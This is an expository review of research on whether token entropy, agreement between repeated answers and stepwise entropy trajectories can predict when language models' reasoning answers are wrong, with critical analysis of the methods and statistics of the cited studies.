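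This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the right answer had lower entropy in only 50.9% of same-question pairs. The two studies used different models, but they also made different comparisons. Zhou and colleagues compared single attempts, whereas Ding and colleagues compared averages over all right and wrong attempts at a problem, which reduces noise. Suppose a problem has ten right and ten wrong attempts, and entropy follows a bell curve of the same width in each group. If entropy identified the right attempt in 65% of single pairs, the two averages would be in the right order about 89% of the time. The 88% is therefore good evidence that entropy differs between right and wrong attempts at the same problem, but it overstates how reliably entropy would distinguish a right answer from a wrong one in a single pair.

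The sampling temperature may also have made wrong answers unusually easy to spot. The diagnostic study used a temperature of 1, at which the model solves 48% of the problems, compared with 67% at 0.25. A lower temperature would therefore avoid many of the errors in the sample. An unlucky draw could both derail a solution and leave the model unsure how to continue.

Consistent with this, they also found that wrong answers had higher entropy on problems the model usually solved than on problems it usually failed. Entropy thus seems better for detecting occasional mistakes than consistent ones, which another attempt is least likely to fix.

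The repair method in *REWIND* uses entropy to decide where to restart a solution. It finds the highest-entropy token, searches up to five tokens back for the sharpest rise in entropy, moves back to a nearby punctuation mark or line break, and regenerates everything after it. It then uses a score based on the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. Adding these guided restarts to a method that already restarted at random points raised accuracy on MATH500 from 72.6% to 77.6%. Adding the same number of restarts at randomly chosen punctuation marks raised it to only 73.2%, so most of the gain came from the choice of location. Restarting at the highest-entropy token itself gave 74.2%.

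On average, the guided restarts corrected 46 wrong answers per run and made 21 correct answers wrong. Ding and colleagues inspected the remaining failures by hand. On 7.6% of all problems, the model was wrong without any noticeable spike in entropy, as with the 99% digit. On another 14.8%, the method found a spike, but regenerating the text didn't produce a correct answer.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also reports higher entropy in failed attempts, across six training objectives and two model sizes within a single model family. However, the trained models with lower overall token entropy were not consistently better at reasoning. A lower average can reflect fewer errors, but it can also reflect less variety in the correct solutions a model finds.

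### High-entropy tokens as forks

Some researchers interpret high entropy at a token as a sign that the solution could branch there. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. They call the high-entropy fifth "forking tokens" because these tokens appear to set the direction of the reasoning. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, just above the threshold, so an even choice between "So" and "Thus" would count as a fork.

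To test this, they changed the sampling temperature either at the forking tokens alone or at all the other tokens. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt accuracy more than lowering it elsewhere, which suggests that variety at these positions is useful. Raising it did far less harm at the forking tokens than elsewhere, where it could turn the output into nonsense. The second result is weaker evidence that these tokens are forks in the reasoning, because extra randomness would also do little harm if many of them were only choices of wording.

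Wang and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces the tokens in attempts that a checker marks as correct. Restricting the updates to the top 20% of tokens by entropy raised the average score of Qwen3-32B on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7%. It made almost no difference for Qwen3-8B (53.7% and 54.2%), while training that model on the other 80% of tokens made it much worse. Llama-3.1-8B also did better when trained only on forking tokens, but Wang and colleagues found this less convincing because both versions scored poorly. These experiments show which tokens are worth training on, but they don't test whether entropy predicts errors.

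Later work supports the description of high-entropy tokens more than the claim about their role. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found the same split between connectives and formula fragments in a sample of more than 4,000 responses, and noted that some low-entropy tokens are overconfident errors. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified planning tokens by their function in the solution. Most of them had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the rest seemed to reflect variation in phrasing.

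High-entropy tokens also cluster. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) used them as starting points for alternative solutions, and the pass rate rose from 12.0 to 15.3 when the method had to space those points at least a tenth of the trace apart. Even real hesitation may be a poor predictor of whether a solution is correct. In Mallappa's traces, confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect solutions, though incorrect ones contained slightly more of these words.

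Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split token entropy into its sources. They list connectives and formatting tokens in advance and call everything else content. If s is the total probability of the listed tokens, then

H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

In the "So" or "Thus" example, s is 1 and all 0.693 nats come from the middle term. Papamichalis and Ruane found that, in a small reasoning model, connectives and formatting accounted for the high entropy of up to 41% of the top fifth of tokens by entropy. For GPT-2, an early language model, the figure was zero.

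But connectives can carry information about what follows. In the same reasoning model, knowing which connective the model had written reduced uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats. Grammar may explain part of this reduction, because different words tend to follow "since" and "thus", but "however" can also introduce a different method.

Measuring entropy only where the model calculates can reduce the influence of wording. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, consider only numbers that do not appear in the question and use the highest entropy among them as the score. This excludes words like "So" and "Thus", but a wrong digit to which the model assigns 99% probability still has low entropy and so appears correct.

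*Reasoning Pattern Matters* proposes testing a fork directly by swapping the token, letting the model continue and seeing whether the outcome changes. *CreditFilter* (2026) separates the probability that two independent draws at a position would differ, 1 − Σ p(v)², from the effect of the choice on the chance of a correct final answer. The probability is 0.5 for "So" and "Thus", though choosing between them has almost no effect, and only 0.02 for the wrong digit, which may determine whether the model solves the problem. Token entropy reflects only the probability that draws differ. Estimating the effect on correctness takes many continuations from every position, 32 in one version of the *CreditFilter* procedure, and an answer key to mark them.

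## Agreement between repeated answers

Token entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the result, and it is low when a model is confidently wrong. Comparing only the final answers of repeated attempts removes the effect of wording. Disagreement between the answers reveals errors that the model makes on only some runs, but the comparison misses an error that it makes on every run.

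### Majority voting and answer entropy

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting, under the name self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 traces per question and kept the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the trace's length-adjusted probability gave almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, because the model assigned similar probabilities to all its traces. They also found that the share of traces that gave the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and proposed using it as a measure of uncertainty.

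Answer entropy uses the same samples but takes account of the losing answers too:

1. Sample k traces for the question.
2. Extract the final answer from each.
3. Merge answers that are equivalent.
4. Count each answer and divide by k to get its share, p(a).
5. Compute H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a).

Suppose ten attempts give 42 six times, 36 three times and 40 once. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.898 nats

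and the majority answer is 42. If all ten attempts at another question give 36, the answer entropy is zero, whether 36 is right or wrong.

Merging equivalent answers can change both the entropy and which answer is most common. If the six 42s are written as "42" three times, "42.0" twice and "$42" once, a program that compares raw text counts five different answers. The entropy rises to 1.505 nats, and "42" only ties with "36".

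The estimate also depends on how many answers the researcher samples. If a model gives a particular answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it in about a third of cases, so a measured entropy of zero does not prove that the model has no alternative answer. The sampling temperature also affects the estimate, as it does for token entropy.

Answer entropy is a single score for all ten attempts at a question, so it can't be used to choose among them. Voting can improve accuracy because it selects the answer with the largest share of the attempts.

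### Answers in words, programs and proofs

Merging is easy in mathematics because a short program can check that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Sentences are harder. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping answers by meaning and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers share a group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled sentences s that express it:

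p(c) = Σ p(s), and semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

"Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France because each entails the other. A second language model or a purpose-built classifier checks for entailment.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. One of the sets contained mathematical word problems. Semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the sentences' probabilities without grouping. Since both measures use repeated sampling, the difference shows how much of the ungrouped entropy reflects phrasing.

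Grouping also causes errors. One model was asked when a television service launched, and it answered "1998" on one run and "1 October 1998" on two others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged the question.

A simpler version ignores the sentence probabilities and counts how many samples fall in each group, as in the example with 42 and 36. It performed about as well in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, and it works with commercial models that return only text. However, it requires just as many samples, and ten answers can still require up to 90 entailment checks.

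Programs need a different test of equivalence because two programs can look nothing alike and do the same thing, and no general procedure can decide whether they do. In practice, one can run them on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match, though programs in the same group may still differ on an untested input. Proofs can't be grouped by their final answers, because every attempt ends with the statement it set out to prove. A proof checker such as Lean can check directly whether a formal proof is valid. For a proof in ordinary prose, one can ask a model repeatedly whether it is valid, but agreement among the verdicts shows only that the model is consistent.

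### Why agreement should predict correctness

Wang and colleagues argued that correct solutions, however varied, arrive at the same answer, while incorrect ones arrive at different answers. The answer format limits how much wrong answers can differ. Two random guesses at an AIME answer, which is a whole number from 0 to 999, match once in a thousand times, while two independent wrong answers to a four-option question match at least a third of the time.

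This argument gives no reason to expect that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that agreement does match accuracy for some models, and proposed an explanation. They group a model's answers by meaning and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They call the model semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most common answer is right.

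The explanation concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Training penalises a base model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time and that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering that answer's probability to 60% would reduce the relevant part of the penalty from 0.696 to 0.673 nats. If training reliably finds improvements this simple, it should remove this mismatch.

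Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They also conjecture, with partial theoretical support, that training should find the adjustment only if it is easy for the network to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall it must change the probabilities of its first words. It can do this only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to answer "Paris". That prediction requires information about the distribution of its own answers, but not about which answer is right.

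The theory therefore predicts calibration in base models that answer immediately. It does not predict this for models trained with other objectives, or for models that must reason before they can predict their answer. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

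Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, were often overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that training on preferences between answers is responsible. Calibration remained fairly good after the model learned to imitate example answers, a stage that uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, but became much worse after preference training.

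Chain of thought made models underconfident on some problems and overconfident on others. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin. A majority vote still picks the right answer in such cases, but the winning answer's share of the votes underestimates its chance of being right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder mathematics.

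To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Calibration was better where this prediction was more accurate, as the theory implies, but the evidence is a correlation across five model sizes and three answer styles on one dataset.

### The cost in samples, and the comparison with token entropy

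Each additional sample costs a full trace. Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples usually delivered most of the gain in accuracy. For predicting errors, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* gives the AUROC of agreement, averaged over three open-weight reasoning models:

| Subject | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
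| Other science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |

With two samples, the agreement score can take only two values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. The model's stated confidence after a single mathematics trace did about as well, at 0.713. Averaging agreement and stated confidence over two traces gave 0.842, more than either achieved alone with eight traces, so the two signals evidently contain different information.

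*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate of 60.3%, so it saved computation but did not identify which answers to trust.

Token entropy needs only one trace, but at the final answer it is much less dependable than entropy over repeated answers. Althoubi compared the two on eight open-weight models, with eight samples per problem. Entropy over the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879. For the entropy of the tokens that spell out the answer, AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. The trace has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it. Althoubi cites Bahuguna's finding that in samples that disagreed with the majority, the model favored its own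 answer token by a median of 20.52 nats, or odds of about 800 million to one, as strongly as in samples that agreed.

Averaging entropy over the whole trace avoids this problem. Its AUROC of 0.746 in the *REWIND* study is closer to agreement's, although that figure comes from a different model. All these comparisons are largely between different problems, so a signal can score well by detecting difficulty.

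*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast. A model with 0.5 billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, an answer entropy of 1.922 bits. If the model answered without reasoning first, the two figures can't describe the same distribution, because a near-certain "D" would appear in almost every sample. The sampling settings probably differed. If so, much of the contrast comes from the settings rather than the choice between token entropy and answer entropy.

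### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples and the greedy answer all give the same wrong meaning. An answer with a 95% probability passes this test almost half the time, so the model may still give other answers. They measured how well semantic entropy separates errors from right answers for four models on two sets of factual questions. Its AUROC was between 0.821 and 0.923 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.363 and 0.543 on self-consistent errors. The second result follows almost from the definition, since unanimous errors have close to zero entropy and right answers can't have much less. A probe trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.792 on self-consistent errors about science, where semantic entropy scored 0.461. This suggests that the activations contain information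 about these errors that agreement between answers doesn't capture.

Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors, because training rewards a model for predicting text, including text that repeats a popular mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

Repeated errors can be very common on hard questions. In Ding's study, 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which were released in 2025 and do not reason at length unless told to. The questions came from AIME and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table shows how often at least 80% of the samples agreed on a GPQA question, and how often the majority answer was wrong in those cases.

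| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong in those results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did but were no more accurate. A smaller test of Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern. When agreement was high, the majority answer was still wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some GPQA answer keys may be mistaken, which would inflate all these error rates.

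As models become more accurate, repeated errors seem to make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Tan and colleagues found that, as models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, science questions on which a model's wrong answers varied became much rarer, while those on which it consistently repeated the same wrong answer stayed level or rose slightly. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had reasoning models take a law-school admission test five times. When they missed a question, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. On 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and changed none from right to wrong.

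Reasoning appears to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the network unchanged, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the figure rose from 0.379 without reasoning to 0.509 with it. It rose in all ten such comparisons. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right, from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and across the eight models voting removed about a quarter of the errors on competition mathematics with or without reasoning.

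A model may repeat an error because it has a stable preference for one wrong answer, or because something else links the samples in a run. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate a model's preferences among the answers to each question, then simulated independent draws from those preferences. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced almost all of the agreement in runs where the majority was wrong. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. This gap may not reflect a difference between the models, because the GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's students, who wrote their own prompts, while the open-weight runs followed one protocol.

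If a model consistently prefers a wrong answer, taking more samples makes a majority vote less likely to be right. A model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time will almost never be right by majority vote over many attempts. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that voting lowered the chance of success on 56.6% of GPQA questions for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model whose accuracy was near chance. Overall accuracy need not fall, because voting also raises a 60% chance of success to near-certainty. Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single attempt. Neither agreement nor token entropy could identify the questions on which voting hurts. Using either to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at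 most 0.2 points compared with always voting over 64 samples.

### Rewording the question or asking another model

A model may give the same answer every time it is asked a question, yet change its answer when the question is reworded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model gets at least one equivalent wording right, and a "confabulation" if it gets every wording wrong. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, an arbitrary error that changes from sample to sample.) A model can easily meet the criterion for a semantic illusion by luck, since guessing among four options will get at least one of five rewordings right 76% of the time.

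Ding's data give a rough idea of how many confident errors a new prompt exposes. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student on 50% of the GPQA questions, and on 28% it was confidently wrong for every student who ran the question. So on a little under half of the questions with a confident error, another student's prompt and fresh samples did not produce one. The true proportion may be higher, because the 28% includes questions that only one student ran.

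Shuffling the options is another simple check. When Ding did this on 48 questions, the content of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of them, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Evidently, some of the agreement on the original questions depended on the position of the options.

Rewording a question can also change a right answer to a wrong one. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing mathematics questions lowered the accuracy of every model tested, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. Treating disagreement between answers to different wordings as a sign of error will therefore flag some correct answers.

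A second model can reveal an error that the first repeats however the question is worded. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) measure the extra disagreement between models. They take the average dissimilarity between one model's answers and those of other models, then subtract the average dissimilarity among the model's own answers. If a model always answers 36 and the others answer 42 on 80% of their attempts and 36 on the rest, its internal disagreement is 0 and the extra disagreement is 0.8. With five models of similar size, two answers from each predicted errors better than ten answers from one. The extra disagreement was most useful where the first model's own answers varied least. Because this evidence comes from other models, it doesn't show whether the first model could have detected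 its own error.

Checking a model's answer against a second model's is less helpful if the two share mistakes, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Ding looked only at questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 such questions, as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, and as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. By chance, the answers would have matched on 27% to 38% of them. Much of the difference between the studies arises because Tan and colleagues include questions that the second model answers correctly, and because their questions have no fixed options, which makes identical wrong answers less likely. On 6 of the 46 questions in Ding's comparison, all four models were wrong, though the answer key may be at fault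 for some of these.

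## How uncertainty changes as a solution unfolds

A researcher can track a model's uncertainty about the final answer by stopping a trace after each step, sampling several completions from that point and computing their answer entropy. The resulting series of values, called an entropy trajectory, can show when in the solution the sampled answers start to agree, which can't be seen by comparing only the answers of complete attempts.

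### Sampling answers after every step

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested whether these trajectories predict correctness. Zhao had the model write one trace per problem and cut it wherever a new step began, usually at a label such as "Step 3:". After each step, the model wrote five short completions at temperature 0.7, and the answer entropy of the five results gave H(k), the uncertainty after step k. A trace passes the monotone test if

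H(k+1) ≤ H(k) + 0.01 nats for every k

The violation count is the number of steps at which entropy rises by more than this tolerance. The total drop is the entropy after the first step minus the entropy after the last.

Suppose the five completions after step 1 give 42 twice and three other answers once each, for an entropy of 1.332 nats. After step 2 they split three to two (0.673), after step 3 four to one (0.500), and after step 4 they all give 42 (0). This trace passes because entropy falls at every step. If the completions after step 3 had instead split two, two and one (1.055), the rise from step 2 would have counted as one violation, but the total drop would still be 1.332.

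| Model and problems | Traces that pass | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K (pilot) | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 of GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

Accuracy was lower with each additional violation. On MATH500, it fell from 63.7% with no violations to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The total drop in uncertainty, which Zhao measured only in the pilot, had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.059). Zhao concluded that the shape of the trajectory matters rather than the size of the drop.

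### Shape, size and difficulty

Differences in difficulty could produce the same pattern. A trace passes the test if its entropy never rises, even if it never falls. On an easy problem, all five completions may agree from the first step, so the trace passes with a total drop of zero. On a harder problem, entropy may fall from 1.332 to 0.500 and the answer still be wrong. Ranking by total drop puts the harder problem higher because its entropy started higher. In the pilot, wrong answers had slightly larger drops on average, 0.68 nats against 0.59 for right ones.

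The test result also depends on how uncertain the model is, even when that uncertainty never changes. Suppose that after each of five steps a model has a 70% chance of giving one answer and a 30% chance of giving another. Entropy estimated from only five completions will rise and fall by chance, so only about 11% of such traces will pass. If the chances are instead 99% and 1% at every step, about 82% will pass.

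In the pilot, Zhao tried to control for difficulty by measuring how often three separate full attempts at each problem agreed. Traces that passed the test still had 2.37 times the odds of a right answer after adjusting for this agreement, the number of steps and the length of the question. Within each level of agreement, traces that passed were 18 to 24 percentage points more accurate. This is evidence that difficulty doesn't explain the whole effect, but three attempts measure difficulty crudely. A problem that the model solves 80% of the time will produce three matching answers at least half the time, so it will often be grouped with problems the model always solves. Zhao acknowledges in the limitations section that difficulty remains uncontrolled. A stricter test would compare several traces of the same problem, but Zhao had only one trace for each.

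Simpler signals did about as well as the monotone test in the pilot. On the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, the monotone test scored 0.311, the entropy after the last step 0.313, and preferring traces with fewer steps 0.310. At the coverage Zhao used to compare them, with 73.7% of the problems answered, the monotone test was 68.8% accurate and the number of steps 65.6%. Ranking problems by agreement between full attempts gave 70.6% with three attempts and 69.7% with five. With 221 answered problems, these differences are well within chance. Three attempts used 831 tokens per problem, compared with Zhao's estimate of about 1,500 for the monotone test.

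The pilot's overall accuracy is a bigger concern. The model solved 63.0% of the 300 problems but about 89.5% of the full set from which Zhao had drawn them at random. It made 111 errors in the pilot and only about 138 in the full run. Chance in drawing the sample can't plausibly explain this, so something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the program that extracted the answers. The appendix gives no reason, but it reports that accuracy was also higher in three further runs of 300 problems with other random seeds. In those runs, traces that passed were more accurate by 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, a mean of 9.1. That is close to the 11.5 points of the full run and far from the pilot's 21.9, so the full run is the better guide to the size of the effect. But the difficulty controls, the comparison with simpler signals and the result for the total drop all come from the pilot.

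### An independent reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, publicly registered an analysis plan and then repeated the study on both full benchmarks with four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, traces that passed were 9.6 points more accurate on GSM8K and 27.5 points more accurate on MATH500, close to Zhao's results. The total drop in entropy was again uncorrelated with correctness on GSM8K (−0.018), but on MATH500 the correlation was 0.414. The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

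| Model | Problems | Passes the test | Violation count | Last-step entropy | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.486 |
| | MATH500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 | 0.517 |
| | MATH500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 | 0.589 |
| | MATH500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 | 0.730 |
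| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 | 0.779 |
| | MATH500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.758 |

Violation count predicts correctness in every row, but entropy after the last step predicts it better in seven of the eight. This fits the explanation based on problem difficulty. When most problems are hard, most trajectories start with high entropy, so the total drop depends mainly on where they end, but when many problems are easy, differences in the starting point obscure this. The model's uncertainty at the end seems to matter more than the path it took there.

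Last-step entropy owes part of its advantage to how answers were marked. Cochran counted a problem as solved if most of the last five completions were right, and computed last-step entropy from the same five completions. On 100 MATH500 problems, marking the original trace's own answer instead lowered the AUROC of last-step entropy from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC of the violation count stayed at 0.660.

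One part of Zhao's claim about size held up. Among traces with at least one violation, the size of the largest rise had little or no correlation with correctness in any of the eight cases. Zhao also checked that varying the tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats didn't affect the result, but this is less informative. Five answers can split in only seven ways, and the closest two entropies are 0.105 nats apart, so a tolerance in that range can hardly change the result.

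The method also transfers poorly to models that write long traces. Only 17 of the DeepSeek model's 1,319 GSM8K traces and 3 of its 500 MATH500 traces passed the test. Long traces have more chances to fail, and the 600-token limit cut many of them off before they reached an answer. The limit also cut off 36% of Qwen's traces on MATH500. Raising it to 1,280 tokens reduced this to 3.2%, and the total drop in entropy remained predictive.

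### Calibration at later steps

Zhao also asked whether token probabilities become better calibrated as a solution proceeds. For each step, Zhao averaged the tokens' log-probabilities, converted the average into a confidence between 0 and 1, and compared that confidence with whether the final answer was right. The expected calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, which Zhao attributes to growing overconfidence.

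The calibration error probably increases simply because the model is wrong more often on the problems left by the eighth step, with no change in what the token probabilities reveal. At the first step, the conversion gave every trace a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818, and the average hardly changed at later steps. With confidence stuck at about 0.81, the calibration error is just its distance from the accuracy, which is 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18 at the first step. An error of 0.312 at the eighth step implies an accuracy of about 50%. Only traces with at least eight steps count toward that figure (42 according to one appendix table, 25 according to another), and long traces are more often wrong.

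The size of the error is also somewhat arbitrary. Another conversion, which ranked the traces identically, gave 0.133 at the first step. At the full run's accuracy of 89.5%, a confidence of 0.81 would have been too low.

### Falling uncertainty and the right answer

A model's uncertainty can fall as it shifts toward a wrong answer. If its probabilities for the right answer and one wrong answer go from 50/50 to 10/90, entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, even though the right answer is now one-fifth as likely. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) state the condition under which falling entropy is a good sign. Among the steps that reduce answer entropy, the log-probability of the right answer must rise on average. Next-token prediction doesn't guarantee this, but they argue that training on reasoning that leads to correct answers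 should produce it.

They measured the correlation between answer entropy and −ln p(right answer) along each trace in 16 open-weight models. A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to gain probability as the model becomes more certain. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the average correlation was −0.32 in the base model and 0.76 in the instruction-tuned version. Most other pairs showed the same change, although the Qwen2.5 base models already had clearly positive correlations on GSM8K. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are well calibrated, but they studied short answers to different questions, so the two results don't conflict.

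The relationship can reverse on harder problems. A DeepSeek reasoning model had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on algebra problems from the harder MATH benchmark. On the algebra problems, the right answer usually became less likely as the model grew more certain. Falling uncertainty is therefore least reliable on difficult problems, where a warning of errors would be most useful.

An earlier study by Guo (2025), *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, found that entropy fell faster in correct traces than in wrong ones, and often did not fall at all in wrong traces on harder topics. However, Guo computed entropy with a second model that was given the correct answer, so the result doesn't show that the original model had access to a usable signal. In *InfoDensity* (2026), average token entropy also fell over the course of wrong traces in three of five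 models, and the change at a single step was too noisy to show whether that step was correct. Some training methods, such as *ERR+* (2026) and *ETR* (2026), still reward models for falling entropy.

### Learning from the whole curve

Token entropy gives a much finer curve than sampled answers and needs no extra completions. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures instability by counting the places where entropy climbs steeply over a short window and the places where it stands well above its lowest value so far. Spikes were 1.7 to 3.6 times as frequent in a small mathematics model's wrong solutions as in its right ones. But longer solutions collect more of both counts, and the score doesn't divide by length. Also, many tokens have almost no entropy, so the lowest value so far soon approaches zero. From then on, the second count is just the number of high-entropy tokens, regardless of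 their order.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) summarised each curve by its average level in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. The researchers did this for entropy and two related measures, then trained a simple classifier to predict correctness for each of five small models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807 on GSM8K. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, it reached 0.799 for one model but was close to chance for two others. Wrong traces generally had higher uncertainty from start to finish, so the level of the curve may provide much of the signal.

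They also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens alone, which would let a program abandon a bad trace early. But 300 tokens would often include the whole solution if the smaller models' GSM8K solutions were about as long as Qwen2.5-7B's in Zhao's pilot, which averaged 235 tokens.

On harder problems, predictions from partial traces do not reliably beat simple baselines. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) tests a method that updates an estimated chance of success as the trace grows. On AIME problems, updating from a single score gave more accurate probabilities than a moving average, improving the Brier score by 0.182. But it ranked traces less well than the best of the simple baselines, which included one using length, with an AUROC 0.107 lower.

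In *Confidence Geometry*, Liu and colleagues trained a network called NeuralConf on the confidence curve itself instead of on chosen features. Its input is Fu and colleagues' token confidence, computed from the 20 most probable tokens, at each of the last 2,048 positions. The network is convolutional, so it detects local patterns along the sequence, and it outputs a score between 0 and 1.

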